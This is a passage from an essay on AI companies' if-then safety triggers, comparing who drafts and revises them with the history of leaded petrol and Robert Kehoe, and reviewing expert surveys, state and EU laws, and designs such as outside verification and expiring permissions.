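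To see the conflict in the worked example, suppose one company may not change its triggers for five years. The chance that it responds to a danger it detects, k, is 0.9, but its list and tests go out of date, so the chance of naming and detecting the danger, d, falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Another company revises its triggers freely. It keeps d at 0.7, but it can also change the triggers to avoid responding, so k is only 0.45. Both rules work 31.5 percent of the time (d × k) and have an expected cost of 28.3, slightly below the 30 for restricting the technology or waiting.

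A single rule can have both faults if it is hard for outsiders to change and easy for its author to interpret. One rule in the history of leaded petrol had both.

### Robert Kehoe's promise

In October 1924, five workers who had been making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week of one another. Tetraethyl lead was added to petrol to stop car engines from knocking. The following May, the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public, and the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, suspended sales. Ethyl's medical consultant was Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate hazards in the factories.

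Kehoe answered the critics with a recognisable if-then commitment. According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, he promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the distribution of leaded petrol would be "discontinued from that moment". The promised response was as strict as anything in a scaling policy, but Kehoe did not say what would count as showing a danger or who would judge. Dr Touart, who had treated many of the poisoned workers, argued instead that because leaded petrol was under suspicion, companies should keep it off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

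Kehoe's version won. A committee of seven experts spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" at present for a ban. It also warned that wider use or longer exposure might reveal a hazard, and urged that the investigation continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to leave further research to the industry. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

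Most of that work went through Kehoe. The industry built his laboratory and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director from 1925 to 1958 (Berney, 1993, *Round and Round It Goes*). When he found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers who lived far from any industry, he concluded that lead was natural in the body and harmless at ordinary levels. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. He reported no poisoning in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

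Collingridge knew this history. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the domination of a research field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". He listed it, along with unequal funding and official secrecy, among the arrangements that hide experts' bias.

Others then relied on the claim of safety. In 1936, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising its petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. Doctors treated 60 to 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood as the upper limit of normal. Some in Baltimore argued for 50 in the 1950s and for 40 in the 1960s, but Berney points out that a lower limit threatened public health departments as well as the lead industry, because it meant more poisoned children for them to find and treat. Baltimore gave up on removing lead paint preventively, partly because landlords objected and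 partly because officials calculated that enforcement would take 100 person-years of inspectors' time. These officials had no stake in lead, but they lacked the resources to do what a stricter standard would have required.

The challenge came from outside the field, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth and kept finding lead contamination in his samples. In a 1965 paper, he estimated that preindustrial air had contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, which made Kehoe's safe level 200,000 times the natural one. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked his department to dismiss him.

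Patterson's data alone did not end leaded petrol. The Senate held hearings in 1966, and from 1970 the federal government paid for research on children, which ended the industry's monopoly on evidence. General Motors, which had sold Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, 48 years after Kehoe had promised to stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed it was dangerous. Ethyl sued and won at first, but the agency won on appeal in 1976.

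Patterson's admirers wrote most of this history. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the European account, did influential research on lead and children's intelligence, and the industry attacked him for it. But the promise and many of Kehoe's figures come from the published records of the conference and the Senate hearings. It is harder to judge how much of the delay to blame on the rule, because the companies also had factories, patents and engines designed around lead, and would surely have resisted without any promise or safe limit. The rule probably lengthened the delay by giving officials a respectable reason not to investigate.

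The promise was therefore rigid for everyone outside the industry, who had to meet an unwritten standard of proof. The industry controlled most of the evidence and could always point to another uncertainty. AI triggers are better because companies publish at least a rough description of the capability that would set them off. Nobody has Kehoe's monopoly either, since universities, government institutes and groups such as METR also test models. But the companies still decide how much access outside testers get, and they can redact the testers' findings.

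### The dangers on the companies' lists

METR's comparison of twelve company policies, as they stood in December 2025, includes a list of the dangers that each one covers. A count of the entries shows how similar the lists are:

| Danger | Policies that list it, out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
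| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

Nearly every policy covers the risk that AI will help terrorists make a weapon, but only Cohere's and NVIDIA's cover the risk that it will unfairly refuse people jobs or loans. To this extent, the drafters do decide which harms count. Laws may still cover the omitted harms, as laws against discrimination do, but no AI company has to delay a model because of them.

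The count doesn't show why the lists agree. Companies may have copied one another or followed METR, which introduced the idea. They may also have reached the same conclusion separately, because weapons and cyberattacks cause sudden, measurable harm, the kind that suits a trigger. Both explanations are probably partly right. If copying explains much of the agreement, eleven similar lists are much weaker evidence than eleven independent judgements would be.

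There is less evidence that the wording has become hard to change. All twelve policies contain an update clause by METR's count, and Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in about three years. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports researchers' complaint that the policies lack a clear mechanism for regular updates. The complaint is compatible with those clauses, because a company can reserve the right to change its policy without saying when it will do so, on what evidence, or with whose agreement.

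Some policy wording commits the company to so little that it hardly needs changing. METR quotes xAI's policy as setting out the thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so the company could ignore all of them without violating that sentence.

For voluntary policies, then, a company's freedom to change its own policy is the more serious of the two faults. Laws could reverse this, since a legislature takes much longer to amend a statute than a company takes to edit its policy.

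### What the laws leave to the companies

California, New York and the European Union have each given if-then commitments some legal backing, but in all three, companies still write the triggers.

| Law or code | Who writes the triggers | What public authorities add | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer | A definition of catastrophic risk, and duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
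| New York's RAISE Act, with the amendments agreed in December 2025 | The developer | Similar duties, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and a new oversight office | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's code of practice | The developer | Four dangers that every signatory must assess, and a requirement for measurable tiers | The European Commission, with fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

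Under the Californian law, a broken promise can now lead to a fine, which should raise k. But the law does little to stop a developer from changing the promise. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the procedure is the same whether the change strengthens or weakens the framework.

The penalty is meant to make commitments reliable, but it may also lead companies to make fewer precise ones. If a company risks a fine for breaking a precise commitment but not for omitting one, its lawyers have a good reason to prefer "may" to "will".

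The state sets one boundary that the company can't move. California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition resembles the companies' preference for sudden, severe harms. It excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total. The legislature seems to have written into law a limitation that first appeared in voluntary policies, though its members may have chosen it on its merits.

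New York came closer to setting a trigger of its own. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts, not the company, would have had the final say on what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed amendments replaced the ban with requirements much like California's and were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

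Europe's code leaves developers the least freedom of the three. It names four dangers that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each signatory still defines its own tiers for each danger. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its main policy, but its companion policy later listed manipulation, though without capability levels. Public authorities thus put a danger back on the list, which shows that whoever drafts the list first doesn't always decide what it finally includes.

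### What 166 experts wanted

The largest survey on who should set the triggers dates from before any of these laws. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. They came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and between 126 and 128 of them answered this question:

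| Who should set the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts most disliked the one that left companies to set the thresholds. They were almost as unhappy with letting companies go first and governments take over later, which is roughly what has happened. Their reason is probably conflicts of interest. The statement that these can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest average rating, 1.54.

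The survey also shows that both sides of the conflict over revision appeal to experts. Participants agreed strongly that thresholds should be enforceable (mean 1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47), by which the researchers meant frequently updated. Few seem to have seen these aims as conflicting. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of both statements may have confused people, so the averages suggest that experts want both but are not evidence that both can be achieved together.

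Private-sector participants were less supportive of outside involvement. When asked whether a company should notify an independent public body after passing a capability threshold, they gave an average score of 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, but some participants volunteered doubts.

The case for a broader panel holds even if companies are honest. As Koessler and colleagues put it after discussions at the AI Action Summit in Paris, setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is partly a question of values. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's first policy by the think tank IAPS, compared the highest frequencies that other industries tolerate for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. These ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Testing a model can't settle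 which limit to use, even though they differ by a factor of up to a million. IAPS thought that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than any of these limits, but somebody with different values could have defended the company's choice.

A panel would take some of that power from companies, but it would also have members with their own interests. Some participants warned that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

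### Whether a rule is easier to change than a technology

The best-known defender of letting companies draft first is Karnofsky. He describes their policies as prototypes for regulation, in which companies try out tests and safeguards, learn which are practical, and give regulators something to improve. He has financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, so he stands to gain if regulators adopt rules that suit those companies. But he disclosed the ties, unlike one of the public health officials who vouched for leaded petrol in the 1920s, whom Ethyl was secretly paying. He also sometimes argues against the companies' interest, writing that AI developers should face stricter rules than they would write for themselves and that government institutes and civil society groups should publish their own proposals as a check.

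The record so far gives him some support. California, New York and the EU all started from the companies' format, and the EU added to its content. Without the early drafts, legislators might have had to choose between writing detailed triggers for a technology they barely understood and doing nothing. But legislators also adopted the format's gaps, especially in covering gradual harms.

Another reply to the worry about entrenchment is that rules are easier to change than technologies. A company can rewrite a trigger in an afternoon, whereas Britain could not alter the engines of the cars that needed leaded petrol. The history of the American guideline for lead in children's blood appears to support this. *Evolving from Reactive to Proactive Medicine*, a paper on lead in New Orleans, traces the guideline from 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s to 30, 25, 10 and finally 5. Officials had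 cut the guideline to a twelfth of its 1960s level while much of the lead was still in the soil of American cities.

Yet officials could have changed Kehoe's limits just as easily in 1935. Printing a new number would have cost nothing, but meeting its requirements would have been expensive for oil companies, landlords and health departments, and the expense grew with every additional car and painted house. A rule often becomes hard to change because the technology behind it has become hard to change. In such cases the drafter's wording also protects the technology, but entrenchment hasn't moved from the technology to the drafter.

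This suggests that AI triggers will be easiest to tighten while few people depend on the models that a stricter trigger would hold back. As more people come to depend on those models, the triggers may become hard to revise at about the same time as the technology becomes hard to control.

Having several drafters helps only if they are independent. A company with a weak trigger looks bad beside one with a strong trigger, and a regulator can pick the better of the two. Pistillo would have standards bodies write a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Shared definitions would make companies much easier to compare, but a mistake in them would affect every company at once, as Kehoe's did. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could first build a preliminary consensus, which means the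 companies would again write the first draft.

### Making triggers easy to tighten and hard to loosen

A rule that is easier to tighten than to loosen could ease the conflict between binding and revisable triggers. A company could respond at once to a newly discovered danger, but could not weaken a safeguard just because it had become expensive.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has something like this. Countries can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds all of them without their having to ratify it. They first planned to halve the use of CFCs, but by 1992 they had agreed to end it almost completely in industrialised countries by 1996. It helped that manufacturers were developing substitutes, which made stricter targets cheaper to meet. Adding a new chemical is harder, because each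 country has to ratify the amendment. The treaty therefore deals well with a known danger that turns out to be worse than expected, but less well with one that nobody had listed.

American rules on showerheads show how a company might get around such a design. The law limits flow to 2.5 gallons a minute and forbids the Department of Energy from weakening the standard. In 2020 the department kept that limit but redefined a "showerhead" as a single nozzle, so a fixture with four nozzles could use ten gallons a minute. A later administration reversed the change, and the next one restored it. An AI trigger contains far more terms that could be redefined than a limit on water does. Anthropic's exemption for sophisticated insiders in May 2025, for instance, changed who counted as an attacker but kept the name of the security standard.

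A ban on loosening would also make mistakes permanent. The earliest AI triggers were guesses, and some were probably too strict. A company that knew it could never relax a trigger would have good reason to start with a lax one. A delay seems better. The company could tighten its policy immediately, but any change that removed or narrowed a requirement would take effect only after, say, 90 days and with an outside body's agreement. If Anthropic had followed such a rule in 2025, the insider exemption could not have applied to a model released about a week after the change. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, ask for an exception or wait.

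Regulators can also fix the method and let the number change. Since 2012, American health officials have used a national survey to set their reference value for lead at the level that 97.5 percent of young children fall below. As children's exposure declines, the value falls without a new argument about what is safe, and in 2021 it fell to 3.5. For AI, a regulator could fix the acceptable risk and let experts revise the trigger derived from it. A company that wanted a looser trigger would then need evidence that the capability was less dangerous than people had thought, and couldn't simply decide to accept more risk. But until estimates of AI risk improve, the experts would have a lot of discretion.

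The choice of baseline matters here too. If a regulator measured each model against the best one already on sale, the standard would loosen automatically as the industry became more dangerous. OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids that, but it looks more dated every year.

### Outside judges and expiry dates

None of these designs works if the company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) to do this. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a separate expert survey, found more than 60 percent agreement on third-party audits before a model's release for each of the four kinds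 of risk it covered.

An outside judge makes it harder for a company to reinterpret a trigger, but leaves the company free to propose better wording. That separates two powers that Kehoe's industry had combined. But Kehoe was a university professor with his own laboratory, and a government might have accredited him as an independent expert, even though his income depended on the answer. An auditor that an AI company chooses, pays and can replace would be in a similar position, even if its staff were scrupulous.

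Public authorities have different weaknesses. LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, discusses several objections to letting agencies update the definitions in AI legislation. Companies might face sudden changes they can't plan for, agencies might stretch their powers well beyond what legislators intended, and some agencies may lack the knowledge to do the job. LawAI recommends regular reviews on a known timetable, a set procedure, and a competent body with enough data and expert help. California has taken a small step in this direction. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the main definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

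Expiry dates would force such a review, but their effect depends heavily on what expires. If the rule itself expires, its opponents only have to wait. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. An AI company facing an expensive trigger could likewise wait for it to expire.

Putting the expiry date on the permission is safer. The EU approves the active ingredients of pesticides for a limited period, normally up to ten years the first time, and the manufacturer must then apply again with up-to-date evidence. A finding that an AI model is below a trigger could lapse similarly, perhaps after six months, since new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable. The company would then have to retest the model or apply the safeguards.

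If the American committee's finding on leaded petrol had expired in 1931, the government would at least have had to review it when many more cars were on the road. It would probably have renewed the permission, because nearly all the new research would have come from Kehoe's laboratory.
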